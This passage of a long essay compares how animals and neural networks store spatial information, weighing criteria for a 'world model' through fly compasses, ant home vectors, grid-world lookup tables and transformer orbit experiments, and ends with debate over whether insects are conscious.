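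We could still read the board from the answer the program retrieves, since that answer is itself a board. Li and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call "emergent", which requires that no equally simple readout can get the same facts from the system's output. For example, if someone trains a network to report whether a text is favourable, it isn't surprising that its internal activity shows this too.

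Their "learned" condition is the corresponding requirement for the input. A model is learned only if no equally simple readout can get the same facts directly from what the system receives. For example, statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world's cities, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't prove the model built it. Tic-tac-toe is a poor test for the same reason. If the input lists which square each player took on each turn, a simple sum gives the contents of any square. No such sum works for Othello, where one move can flip many pieces.

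So a circuit can be both innate and "learned" in this sense. It meets the condition if it computes something that nobody could easily read from its input. A network can fail the condition even after years of training.

The last condition is that the model should be causal, meaning that changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way we would expect. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One cell's activity tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that cell at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

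### The compass in an insect's brain

Researchers have both recorded and altered the activity of a compass circuit in insects. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a fruit fly's head still while it walked on a ball in a virtual-reality arena. They recorded the activity of cells in its ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. The ball floated on air, and the fly's movements on it controlled the picture on the surrounding screen (*Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex*). The cells divide the ring into 16 wedges, and about five or six neighbouring wedges were more active than the others. This "bump" of activity covers well over 100 degrees of the ring, but its position shows which way the fly is facing.

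The bump moves around the ring as the fly turns. It follows landmarks when the fly can see any. In the dark, it follows the fly's own movements and stays where it is when the fly is still. *A neuronal circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (Green, Adachi and colleagues, 2017) describes two sets of cells that shift the bump, one clockwise and the other counterclockwise. According to *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, signals about how fast the fly is turning reach the ring through a separate population of cells that move the bump.

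If the fly's compass is accurate, a 45-degree turn moves the bump by two wedges, wherever it starts. One procedure therefore works for every heading, but only because the wedges are similar to the headings in their order, with neighbouring wedges standing for neighbouring headings. If someone swapped the connections of two distant wedges, the bump would end up in the wrong place whenever the fly turned past them in the dark. By contrast, suppose the fly had 16 separate detectors, each responding to a landmark in one direction and triggering one movement. The detectors could be anywhere in the brain, in any order, and the fly would behave the same way.

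The pattern of influence among the cells has to match the circle of headings, but the cells don't need to form a physical ring. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* notes that they form an arc in locusts and bees, so the cells at the two ends stand for neighbouring headings despite being far apart. *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that nobody has observed a structural representation in human neuronal activity at any scale. That may be true of people, but the fly's compass is a strong candidate for such a representation in insects.

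In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), Kim, Rouault and colleagues gave flies a false heading by using light to activate cells elsewhere on the ring, creating a second bump. The original bump died away, and the circuit maintained the artificial one. Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) explains that the ring can't represent north and southwest at the same time. This suits a compass, since a fly can face only one way. In a list of independent responses, nothing would switch one entry off when another came on.

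An artificial bump shows that the circuit can hold a heading that its surroundings didn't supply. Li and colleagues' causal condition also requires the heading to affect what the fly does. *Coordination through Inhibition* reports some evidence that it does, from freely moving flies that had to remember a direction. Disrupting the part of the circuit that keeps the bump stable impaired the flies differently from disrupting the part that updates it. This also fits Evans's test, since the disruptions affected general operations that the fly uses for many headings. Disrupting parts of the circuit is a less precise test than moving the bump by 90 degrees and checking whether the fly changes course by the same angle.

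### From a compass to a home vector

In 2017 Stone and colleagues published a model of how a bee could build a home vector from a compass of this kind. According to *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, the model closely follows the wiring of the central complex, the brain region that contains the ellipsoid body. The model stores the home vector as a wave of activity across two sets of eight columns of cells. *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* compares these memory cells to odometers, each of which measures distance in one fixed direction.

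Take one set of columns, with directions $\phi_i$ that are 45 degrees apart. In a simplified version of the model, after the insect has walked distances $d_j$ on headings $\theta_j$, the activity of column $i$ is

$$m_i=m_0-\sum_j d_j\cos(\theta_j-\phi_i),$$

where $m_0$ is the level at which every column starts. Walking 20 metres north lowers the north column by 20 and raises the south column by 20. The east and west columns don't change, and the four in between change by 14 each. The ant from the earlier example, which walked 150 metres in three legs and ended up 50 metres from its nest, would have these levels if every column started at 100:

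| N | NE | E | SE | S | SW | W | NW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 93 | 60 | 51 | 70 | 107 | 140 | 149 |

Adding waves of the same length gives another wave of that length, so the eight levels form a smooth wave however winding the walk was. The wave peaks at 307 degrees, between west and northwest, which is the direction home. The peak is 50 above the average level, which is the distance home in metres. To steer, the model compares the wave with the insect's current heading and turns towards the better match.

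The model also suggests how an insect could use a vector later. The insect could copy the eight levels into long-term memory at a feeder, then recall them on another day to find its way back. *A projectome of the bumblebee central complex* describes cells positioned to carry such memories between the central complex and the mushroom body, a region involved in memory, but their function is not yet known.

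The model shows that the known wiring could do the sum, but this is weaker evidence than a recording of a home vector in a walking ant would be. The compass recordings came from flies, the model is based on bees, and the best behavioural evidence comes from ants. Treating all of this as evidence about one kind of system is an assumption, though a reasonable one because the central complex is similar across insects.

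### A program that learns mazes

These criteria can be difficult to apply even when researchers can inspect every number inside an artificial agent. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a neural network to navigate random mazes on a 10-by-10 grid. The network could see only the three-by-three block of squares around its position, but it carried an internal state of 128 numbers from step to step. Whenever it reached the goal, the researchers returned it to the start without clearing this state. Like the ant, it brought a general procedure to each new place and filled in the details there.

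The agent reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 mazes it had never seen, and its routes became shorter with repetition. So it can't have been looking up complete mazes in a list, although it could have been using rules of thumb that work in most mazes.

To find out what the internal state contained, Li and Liu turned the agent's paths into small images and looked for combinations of the state's 128 numbers that varied with combinations of pixels. The ten best pairs each had a correlation above 0.8. The researchers also replaced the agent's state with one that went with a very good route, and the agent then settled on a successful route in about 50 steps instead of the usual 250 or so. Randomising the part of the new state that matched the path removed this advantage, while randomising the rest made little difference.

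These results are good evidence that the internal state affects what the agent does, but weaker evidence that the state is a model of the maze, because Li and Liu compared it with the agent's own paths and not with the positions of the walls. A memory of one good route would match the path just as well. The path is also the agent's output, so what they found may not count as "emergent". The evidence for a model would be more convincing if they could read from the state the position of a wall that the agent had seen earlier and was no longer walking around.

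### Applying the criteria to the animals

As far as anyone has shown, the hatchling's response to a magnetic field is a receptor in Ramsey's sense. The field is present whenever the turtle responds to it, so there is no evidence that the turtle can use its internal state without the field. An outsider who could read that state might be able to tell roughly where in the gyre the turtle should be, but could tell this just as easily from the field's inclination and intensity. Any model would therefore not be "learned" in Li and colleagues' sense.

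Evans's test is harder to apply to the turtle, because nobody knows whether inclination and intensity contribute separately to the heading. If they do, they are like Evans's names and descriptions, and hatchlings handle unnatural combinations by reusing the parts. If the turtle instead responds to an unfamiliar field as it would to the most similar of several typical fields, its rule is much closer to a list.

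The ant's home vector is a better candidate for a model. Walking ten metres north changes the vector in the same way wherever the ant starts, just as it changes the ant's position, and the ant relies on this match with every step. When the vector stops matching the ant's position, as it did for ants walking on stilts, the ant stops in the wrong place. One could object that a single vector, unlike a map of many places, has no parts to arrange. Artiga distinguishes different notions of structural representation, and whether the vector counts as one depends on which notion we use. It seems better to include it, because the ant depends on how the vector's possible values are related, even though the vector has only one value at a time.

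The ant uses its vector when the nest is too far away to sense, so it meets the weaker version of Clark and Grush's condition. The stronger version would require it to do the sum without walking, and there is no evidence that it can. Evans's test gives a clear result. If someone carries the ant 100 metres east, every direction it takes from its vector will be the right one for an ant 100 metres further west. That would be a strange coincidence if each direction had its own entry in a list.

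Whether the home vector is "learned" depends on what we count as the ant's input. Nothing the ant senses when it finds food shows the way home. But if we count everything it has sensed since leaving the nest, and it walked at a steady speed, the home vector is little more than a sum of its compass readings, which is a very simple readout. Li and colleagues describe the general problem that a long enough record of partial observations often contains the full state of whatever produced them. For an animal, present input is the more sensible choice, because the ant can use its past only through what it has stored. The vector is also "emergent", since an ant's winding search doesn't show the way home.

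The fly's heading is easy to read from the position of a landmark on its eye, so the compass is "learned" only when no landmarks are visible. Clark and Grush's condition is awkward to apply here because the compass stands for the fly's own heading, which is never absent, though the evidence for it can be.

A lookup table fails all of these tests, but an animal could still use one. If an ant looked up a direction for each value of its home vector, the table would still be a list of responses, even though the vector is a state representation.

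| Test | Hatchling's response to a field | Ant's home vector | Fly's compass | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does its structure guide behaviour? | No evidence that it does | Yes, if a single vector has enough structure | Yes | No |
| Can the animal use it when its object is absent? | No evidence that it can | Yes when the nest is out of range, but perhaps only while walking | It works without landmarks, but the heading is never absent | No |
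| Does it have reusable parts? | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a simple readout? | Probably | Yes, in the bee model | Yes | No |
| Is it "learned"? | No | Yes, for present input | Only without landmarks | Does not apply |
| Is it "emergent"? | Probably not, since the heading gives a rough position | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Is it "causal"? | Presumably | Yes, judging by behaviour | Yes, judging by circuit damage | Does not apply |

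Further experiments could settle some of the turtle's entries. Researchers could expose a hatchling to a field that makes it swim south, then change to a field that normally produces no response. If the hatchling kept swimming south, something inside it must have outlasted the cue. They could also measure its heading for all 100 combinations of ten field inclinations and ten intensities. If inclination and intensity contribute separately to the heading, about 20 well-chosen measurements should predict the other 80.

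## Is a world model different in kind from stored information used for action?

In animals and machines, world models, inherited rules and learned habits are all stored information. The term "world model" is therefore useful only if some of the stored information that guides action is not a world model. Some people make the distinction by whether the system learned the information or was built with it, and others by how the information is organised. In this section, "world model" covers both state representations and transition models, but not stored policies.

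### Inherited or learned, rule or model

Origin and organisation vary independently, so there are four combinations, and each has real examples.

| | Rule linking situations to actions | Model of the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited, or supplied by a designer | A loggerhead hatchling's swimming directions | AlphaZero's rules of chess; a rat pup's direction cells |
| Learned | A Breakout program's paddle movements | MuZero's predictions of what follows a move |

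Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes the Breakout program, a neural network that learned from screen images to play a video game very well. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The network's performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which movement goes with which pattern of pixels, and nothing more general about paddles and balls.

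DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go. Before each move, it works out the positions that various moves and replies would lead to. It learned which moves are worth considering and which positions are promising by playing against itself, but its programmers supplied the rules. Those rules are a transition model, since they give the next position for any position and legal move.

DeepMind's later program MuZero was not given the rules to use in its search. It learned to predict what would follow its moves and played all three games about as well as AlphaZero. But it learned to predict only what helps in choosing a move, such as how good the resulting position is, and its training did not require its internal states to match the arrangement of the pieces. The model supplied to AlphaZero was therefore more complete than the one MuZero learned.

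Rats are a mixed case. Their head-direction cells each fire when the head points a particular way, their place cells fire in particular places, and their grid cells fire at regularly spaced points and may measure distance travelled. Wills, Cacucci and colleagues (2010), in *Development of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map in Pre-weanling Rats*, recorded these cells in pups that were just starting to explore, as did a team in Norway led by Rosamund Langston. Both teams found head-direction cells that already worked nearly as well as an adult's. According to Scientific American's *Lost?*, both also found place cells on day 16 after birth, and Langston's team recorded early grid cells that same day, while Wills and Cacucci's team found more mature ones on day 20.

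These pups had hardly left the nest. Wills, Muessig and Cacucci (2014) note in *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* that pups with more experience of the recording box did not have better head-direction cells. They also point out that pups spend their first two weeks crawling, turning and diving among their littermates, which may be all the experience these cells need.

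Recordings from younger pups make this less likely. The preprint *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by day 9 the joint activity of the direction cells already formed a ring, a closed loop of patterns like the headings from north through east, south and west back to north. By day 10 the grid system had its own adult pattern, which repeats in two directions. At that age, a pup's eyes and ears are still closed and it can't yet walk on four legs. The patterns lined up with landmarks only when the pups began to explore, at about day 15. Experience could still have had some influence, because within two days of birth a pup's brain already responds weakly to being turned.

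The pup seems to start with a sense of how directions relate to one another, which experience then ties to a particular room. Calling the result simply inherited or simply learned would therefore be misleading. The cells represent the pup's state but not the consequences of its actions.

The term "learned information" cannot replace "world model", because it would include the Breakout program's responses to pixels and exclude AlphaZero's rules.

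Whether a system's model was programmed or learned does affect how its mistakes are corrected. If someone changed the rules of chess, AlphaZero would keep searching with the old rules until a programmer replaced them. Its search would then follow the new rules immediately, but its learned judgement of positions would still suit the old game. MuZero could adjust without a programmer, but only by playing many more games.

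### One blocked passage

To see what the organisation of information does, suppose an animal lives on a grid of 25 squares and can step north, south, east or west. The columns run from a in the west to e in the east and the rows from 1 in the south to 5 in the north, so c3 is the centre.

If the animal only goes to one place, a lookup table needs 24 entries, one direction for each of the other squares. If it might want to go to any of the 25 squares, it needs 25 such tables, or 600 entries. A transition model records where each of the four steps from each square would take the animal. This requires 100 entries, and the same entries work for every goal.

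The model takes more work to use than a table, where the animal needs to look up only one entry. With the model, the animal could start from the goal and number each square by how many steps away it is, continuing outward until it reaches its own position. It could then follow the numbers down to the goal.

Suppose a rock falls and blocks the passage between b3 and c3. Two entries in the transition model change, because a step east from b3 or west from c3 now leaves the animal where it is. The next search will find a way round the rock, whatever the goal.

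How many table entries become wrong depends on which of several equally short routes the tables use. Suppose they send the animal east or west to the goal's column first, and then north or south. The entry at b3 is then "east" for each of the 15 goals in the three eastern columns, and the entry at c3 is "west" for each of the 10 goals in the two western columns. Neither move works any longer, so 25 entries are wrong, one for every goal.

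If the tables send the animal north or south first, restoring the shortest routes takes 29 changes, spread over 12 squares. Correcting only the entries beside the rock isn't enough. An animal going from b3 to c3 might now step north to b4, but the entry for c3 there is still "south", so it would go back and forth forever.

The tables also don't list which squares connect. Someone who knows the connections can recompute the tables, but an animal that has only the tables must find new routes by trial and error, one goal at a time. Neuroscience News' *Can Language Models Really Understand?* reports a similar weakness in AI models that gave almost flawless driving directions. They failed after unexpected changes, and researchers found impossible structures in the city maps the models had generated.

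But an animal with one destination, such as a first-year starling, may gain little from a model. For a single goal, the table is a quarter of the model's size, needs no search and, with the first kind of route, needs only one correction after the rockfall.

### When the food turns bad

Because psychologists can't count the entries in a rat's brain, they can instead change one fact and see whether the rat's behaviour changes before it has practised in the new situation. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this in 1981 using reward devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. Then, away from the lever, they made some rats ill after the rats ate the kind they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free kind. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food.

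The rats that had become ill after eating the earned pellets pressed less than the others. They couldn't have learned this during the test, because no pellets came. Illness alone doesn't explain it, since both groups had been ill. A stored rule like "in this box, press the lever" would have been the same in both groups. The natural explanation is that the rats combined the knowledge that pressing brings this kind of pellet with the knowledge that this kind of pellet is now bad. Knowing what pressing brings is a small part of a transition model.

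Adams later found that long practice can remove the effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 went on pressing. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. Before the devaluation, an observer would have seen both groups pressing a lever for food. So even in one species doing one task, we can't tell from successful behaviour whether a model or a rule is guiding it.

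Devaluation rules out a table for a single goal, but not a large set of tables. If an animal on the grid had all 600 entries and the food at e3 turned bad, it could switch to the table for another square. An experimenter has to block a passage to distinguish the tables from a transition model.

### Forecasts that depend on habit

In 1993, the computer scientist and neuroscientist Peter Dayan described a way of storing information that lies between a policy and a transition model. His successor representation records, for each starting square $s$, how much the animal can expect to visit every square $s'$ if it goes on behaving as usual:

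$$M(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')$ is 1 if the animal is in $s'$ after $t$ steps and 0 otherwise. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. The animal stores the reward $R(s')$ at each square separately, and combines the two to find how good a square is as a starting point:

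$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

Suppose the animal usually walks straight from a3 to e3, where its trip ends, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. It reaches e3 after four steps, so the entry for that square is $0.9^4$, or 0.66. The table shows the entries for trips starting at a3, before the rockfall and after the animal has got used to a detour through b4 and c4.

| | a3 | b3 | b4 | c4 | c3 | d3 | e3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
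| Straight route | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Detour | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

If food worth 10 units lies at e3, the value of starting at a3 is 6.6. If the food turns bad and the animal sets the stored reward to 0, the value falls to 0 before the animal takes another step. If good food appears at c3 instead, the value becomes 8.1 just as quickly. An animal with a successor representation can therefore pass a devaluation test.

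The animal adapts less well to food away from its usual route. If food appears at a5, only two steps from a3, the value of starting at a3 doesn't change, because the animal never goes from a3 to a5. The rockfall is a bigger problem because it makes five of the seven numbers in the table wrong, along with the forecasts from other squares whose usual routes crossed the passage. In the basic version, the animal corrects these only by walking the new route, and one trip isn't enough to correct them fully.

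The successor representation does contain information about single steps. If $T$ is the table of chances of moving from each square to each other square under the animal's usual behaviour, and $I$ is the table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, then

$$M=(I-\gamma T)^{-1},\qquad T=\frac{I-M^{-1}}{\gamma}.$$

A mathematician who knew $\gamma$ could therefore recover $T$ from $M$. But $T$ covers only what the animal usually does. Unlike a transition model, it doesn't show what would happen after an action the animal never takes.

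| | Table for one goal | Tables for all goals | Successor representation | Transition model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 24 | 600 | 625 | 100 |
| If the food moves | Needs a new table | Switch to another table | Change the stored rewards | Search for the new goal |
| If the passage closes | 1 change | 25 changes | Changes for every route through it | 2 changes |
| Work before each step | Look up one entry | Look up one entry | Compare the values of nearby squares | Search, unless it has kept the route |

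The numbers of changes for the lookup tables assume that they send the animal east or west first.

### Where could the line go?

Serving many goals is good evidence of a model only where the world is too irregular for a short rule. One proposal treats this ability as the difference between a model and a rule, but a short rule can also serve many goals on the open grid. An animal there could follow the instruction "go east or west until you reach the goal's column, then go north or south". This serves all 25 goals as well as the 600 entries do, without any record of which squares connect. After the rockfall, it would keep sending the animal into the rock. The subtraction that may take desert ants from one feeder to another also works for any feeder the ant has a vector for. A model can also serve a single goal, since AlphaZero uses the rules of each game it plays only to win.

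Another proposal is that only a model can answer "what if" questions. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, ranks models by the questions they can help someone answer, and Mitchell illustrates his ranking with the solar system. A lookup table stores answers to a fixed set of questions. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show both. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5 per cent heavier.

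If a model had to be usable for answering questions like the last one, maps and orreries wouldn't be models, and neither would Kelvin's tide predictor, which was Craik's own example. It seems better to specify which questions a model can be used to answer than to reserve the word for simulators. Judged this way, the hatchling's response to magnetic fields is close to a lookup table, and the ant's home vector is like a map with only one place on it.

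A world model also has to do more than answer one "what if" question. A card reading "if the passage at b3 is blocked, go north" holds only a single memorised response. The answers in a transition model can be chained, because the square where one step ends is the starting point for the next. Its 100 entries therefore give the result of all 1,048,576 possible ten-step sequences from any square. *Agentic World Modeling* requires more than one-step prediction, saying that a world model should run forward over many steps, respond correctly to changes in the actions, obey the constraints of its subject and be usable in making decisions. The grid model has all four abilities, though it needs a search procedure to use them. Mitchell points out that maps and orreries are useful only to someone who can read them. In a brain, some other mechanism has to read the model, and she says that scientists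 don't yet understand that mechanism well.

A third possible dividing line is whether the parts are shared across cases, as in Evans's test with names and descriptions. The grid's transition model doesn't fit this test neatly. It has a separate entry for every step from every square, so an animal that loses one entry loses only its information about that step. Yet each entry is useful for many routes and goals, so the entries are shared across tasks but not across squares. The instruction to go east or west first uses the same parts for all squares and all goals, but it isn't a transition model.

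### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested sharing between tasks in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained it on simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in new systems. Then they trained it further on a small set of examples to give the force on a planet at each point of its path.

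Newton's laws connect the two tasks, so a network that had used them to predict paths should have been able to generalize correctly from the examples. The transformer predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense and varied with the sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for different tasks rather than a single law.

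Vafa and colleagues' general method would also work on the grid. An animal that starts at a1 can reach b2 by going east and then north, or north and then east. If it learns that a bell rings after the first route, and it keeps track of which square it is in, it should expect the bell after the second route too, but not in every square. Vafa and colleagues therefore measure both how often a system treats different histories alike when they lead to the same state, and how often it treats different states differently. They need both measures because a system that always gives the same answer would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

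Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to group boards by which moves were legal next rather than by where the pieces were. Knowing the legal moves is enough for the networks' original task, which was to predict the next legal move.

The orbit experiment shows that a system can predict accurately without Newton's laws, and such a system may still have a model. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' motions very well using elliptical orbits, without a law of gravity. His description is closer to Andreas's orrery than to a simulator. A system could have a model like Kepler's and fail every question about forces. Vafa and colleagues found evidence of something more piecemeal than Kepler's model, but their test always compares a network with one model that the researchers chose.

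*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to how the experiment presented positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so at the start of training, the codes of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant bins. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, the network's codes gave only a rough layout of space, in which points on a circular orbit fell into four fuzzy clouds. The force of gravity depends on distance, and that layout was too rough for calculating distances reliably.

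Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how much of the past the networks could use. Networks with a long record fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. Networks that could use only the last few positions developed internal representations of force. This makes sense because, with short enough time steps of length $\Delta t$, Newton's laws need only the last two positions:

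$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf{r}_t-\mathbf{r}_{t-1}-GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the Sun's pull. $GM$ is a number that depends on the Sun's mass.

The two methods can predict the same orbit equally well, but they would need different corrections if the Sun became 5 per cent heavier. Someone using Newton's method would increase $GM$ by 5 per cent and continue predicting, while someone using Kepler's would have to observe enough of the new orbit to fit a new ellipse.

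This suggests a fourth possible line, based on how a system is updated. When one thing in the world changes, a model should need only a small amount of new information to correct every prediction and decision that depends on it. This standard matters more than whether the update is local. A lookup table is even easier to update locally than a model, since replacing one entry leaves the rest unchanged, but the correction doesn't spread to the other cases that need it. A neural network, by contrast, might spread a perfectly good transition model across all its connections, so that learning about one blocked passage changes thousands of them slightly. By this standard, the successor representation does well when food turns bad and poorly when a rock falls, so the answer depends on the kind of change as well as on the system.

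### Is a model just well-organised information?

Someone who doubts that "world model" adds anything can now make a good case. The grid's transition model is itself a lookup table. It differs from the others only because its entries pair a square and a step with the next square, while theirs pair a square and a goal with a step. Zhu describes a similar unity in the general case. If $h$ is what has happened so far, $a$ the next action and $o'$ the next observation, then

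$$p(a,o'\mid h)=p(a\mid h)\,p(o'\mid h,a)=p(o'\mid h)\,p(a\mid h,o').$$

Here $p(a\mid h)$ is a policy, and $p(o'\mid h,a)$ is a forward model that predicts the result of an action. An inverse model, $p(a\mid h,o')$, infers which action led to a result. All three come from one joint distribution, so they seem to be different uses of the same information.

The sceptic can add that the 600 entries already contain the facts about the passages. Anyone who knows how the squares are laid out can check b3's entry for the goal c3. If it is "east", the passage is open; otherwise, it is closed. On this view, the transition model contains nothing extra. Biologists could describe exactly what an animal stores, how it stores it and what it does with it without deciding whether to call the whole thing a model.

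Most of this is right, but the argument from the joint distribution is weaker than it looks. The joint distribution contains a forward model because a forward model is one of its factors. An animal may have only the other factor, the policy, and it can then be impossible to recover the results of its actions from the policy, as it was for the animal that always took the better of two paths across a marsh. In such cases a policy and a model differ in what information they contain, not just in how they organise it.

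Two animals with the same information can make different mistakes if they organise it differently. Suppose both have learned the grid perfectly, one as all 600 table entries and the other as the transition model. They take the same routes, and an observer who knows the layout could recover the same passages from either. Then the rock falls, and each animal discovers it on the way from b3 to c3. The next day both set out from b3 for d3. The animal with the model goes round the rock on its first attempt. The animal with the tables, if it has corrected only the entry for c3, walks into the rock again. It may do so once for each of the other goals to the east.

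The sceptic might reply that the animal could recompute all its tables overnight, much as Sutton's Dyna programs planned between real actions. To do this, the animal would need usable information about which squares connect. It would therefore have a transition model, even if it consulted only the tables while walking.

The sceptic is right that a world model is not something extra added to stored information, and there is no single point at which better organisation turns a rule into a model. But the term "transition model" gives a reason to expect the two animals to behave differently after the rockfall, which "stored information used for action" does not. Similarly, "state representation" gives a reason to expect that a desert ant will miss its nest after someone has carried it.

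## Does having a world model bear on whether an animal is conscious?

Some theories of consciousness hold that an animal has experiences because its brain models the world and the animal's place in it. An animal is conscious in the basic sense used here if it has subjective experience, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel described in 1974 as there being something it is like to be that animal. It doesn't have to think about itself or know that it is having an experience.

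What these theories imply about consciousness depends heavily on what "model" means. Under a broad definition, anything that shares information with its surroundings has a world model. That includes a thermostat, so a theory that equates modelling with experience implies that the thermostat is conscious. A narrower definition requires a transition model that the animal can run while standing still. Nobody has shown that desert ants have one, so the same theory might exclude them. We shouldn't settle whether ants have experiences by choosing a definition. This section therefore uses "world model" in the broad sense unless a theory specifies a narrower one, and each theory needs an explanation of why its kind of model should come with experience.

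### From the midbrain to the insect brain

The philosopher Colin Klein and the honeybee researcher Andrew Barron made the best-known argument of this type in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). In *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016), they restated it for other researchers to comment on.

Klein and Barron begin their argument with people. Damage to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can remove whole kinds of experience, but they find no part of it that people reliably need to be conscious at all. Damage to the midbrain has a much greater effect, and people come round from anaesthesia as structures below the cortex become active again. Klein and Barron follow the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker in concluding that the midbrain and the structures connected with it support the capacity for experience, while the cortex contributes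 much of what people experience.

Merker also proposed an explanation. The superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, receives information from sight, hearing and touch, together with signals about how the eyes and body are moving. Other parts track the body's needs. Together they produce a single model of the animal in its surroundings, weighted by its current needs. Every moving animal has to distinguish the effects of its own movement from movement around it. When a frog turns, for example, the image of the whole pond sweeps across its eyes even if nothing in the pond has moved. Correcting for this once, in a shared model, takes less work than correcting each sense separately. A shared model also helps the animal choose between competing needs, because it combines what the animal lacks with where things are.

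Klein and Barron then argue that different structures in the insect brain perform the same function. The central complex, which contains the fly's compass, combines information from several senses to locate the insect in space and corrects for the insect's own movements. The mushroom bodies support learning, and other groups of cells adjust the insect's responses to hunger and arousal. If a model of this kind gives vertebrates the capacity for experience, it should give insects that capacity too.

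The premises don't all need a model, and those that do need a particular kind.

| Premise | Kind of model it needs |
|---|---|
| An animal can have experiences without reflecting on them | None |
| In people, the capacity for experience depends on the midbrain and connected structures | None |
| These structures support experience by modelling the animal in its surroundings | A state representation that combines position, movement and needs, and guides action |
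| The insect brain does the same job | The same kind of state representation |
| Any brain that does this job has the capacity for experience | The same kind, which must also be sufficient for experience |

None of this requires a cognitive map, so Klein and Barron could be right about insects even if Wehner is right that insects don't have maps. It hardly requires a transition model either. To cancel the effect of a turn, a fly's brain uses a copy of its motor command to predict how the view will shift, but it only has to predict this for the turn the fly is making.

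Klein and Barron do require the model to combine a good deal of information, though. The ant's home vector isn't enough by itself, because the model must also cover what the ant senses around it and the ant's needs.

The argument is about the whole brain. A loggerhead hatchling is a vertebrate with a midbrain, so on this argument it has the capacity for experience whether or not its response to magnetic fields contains a model. That response could be a lookup table in an animal that models many other things, such as where its food is. Showing that one inherited behaviour works without a model therefore gives very little evidence about whether the animal is conscious.

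### What the critics dispute

Key, Arlinghaus and Browman (2016), in *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience or the origin of consciousness*, questioned two of the premises: that the vertebrate midbrain is sufficient for experience, and that it combines the senses into a representation that drives behaviour.

The dispute about whether the midbrain is sufficient for consciousness depends partly on how to read the medical evidence. Klein and Barron cite a study of recovery from anaesthesia, which reported that "only minimal cortical activity is necessary" when consciousness first returns. Sean Allen-Hermanson, a critic, pointed out that this still makes some cortical activity necessary. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, replied that "only minimal" was the important part, and that there was very little activity outside one region of the cortex. Both readings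 are fair, but because some of the cortex was active, the study can't show that the midbrain would have been enough without it.

Mallatt and his co-author Todd Feinberg, who mostly support Klein and Barron, suggest that the cortex in mammals took over functions that older structures once performed alone. If so, we can learn little about animals that never had a cortex from people who have lost part of theirs. Klein and Barron welcome this idea because it would explain why the cortex seems so important in people. But the idea also weakens their own case somewhat, because their evidence about the midbrain's role in experience comes largely from people.

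Even if the midbrain were sufficient for consciousness, evidence from damage and anaesthesia would not show which of its functions was responsible. Such evidence can show that experience stops when a structure stops working. But if the structure both modelled the surroundings and kept the rest of the brain awake, the patient would lose consciousness whichever function mattered.

Other critics accept that insects have the model but deny that this shows they have experiences. One found it uncontroversial that a bee must simulate its own moving body to forage, but was surprised that anyone would call this consciousness. Allen-Hermanson had earlier suggested that bees might be "natural zombies", which do everything a conscious bee would do without being aware of anything.

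Klein and Barron answer that imagining such a bee doesn't show that one could exist, and they expect science to reveal where the thought experiment goes wrong. They also reject the appeal to Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining behaviour by a "higher" mental process when a "lower" one would do. The rule counts against insect experience only if experience is a higher process, and they think experience is ancient and widespread. That is a good reply, but it doesn't give an undecided reader a reason to think that this kind of model comes with experience.

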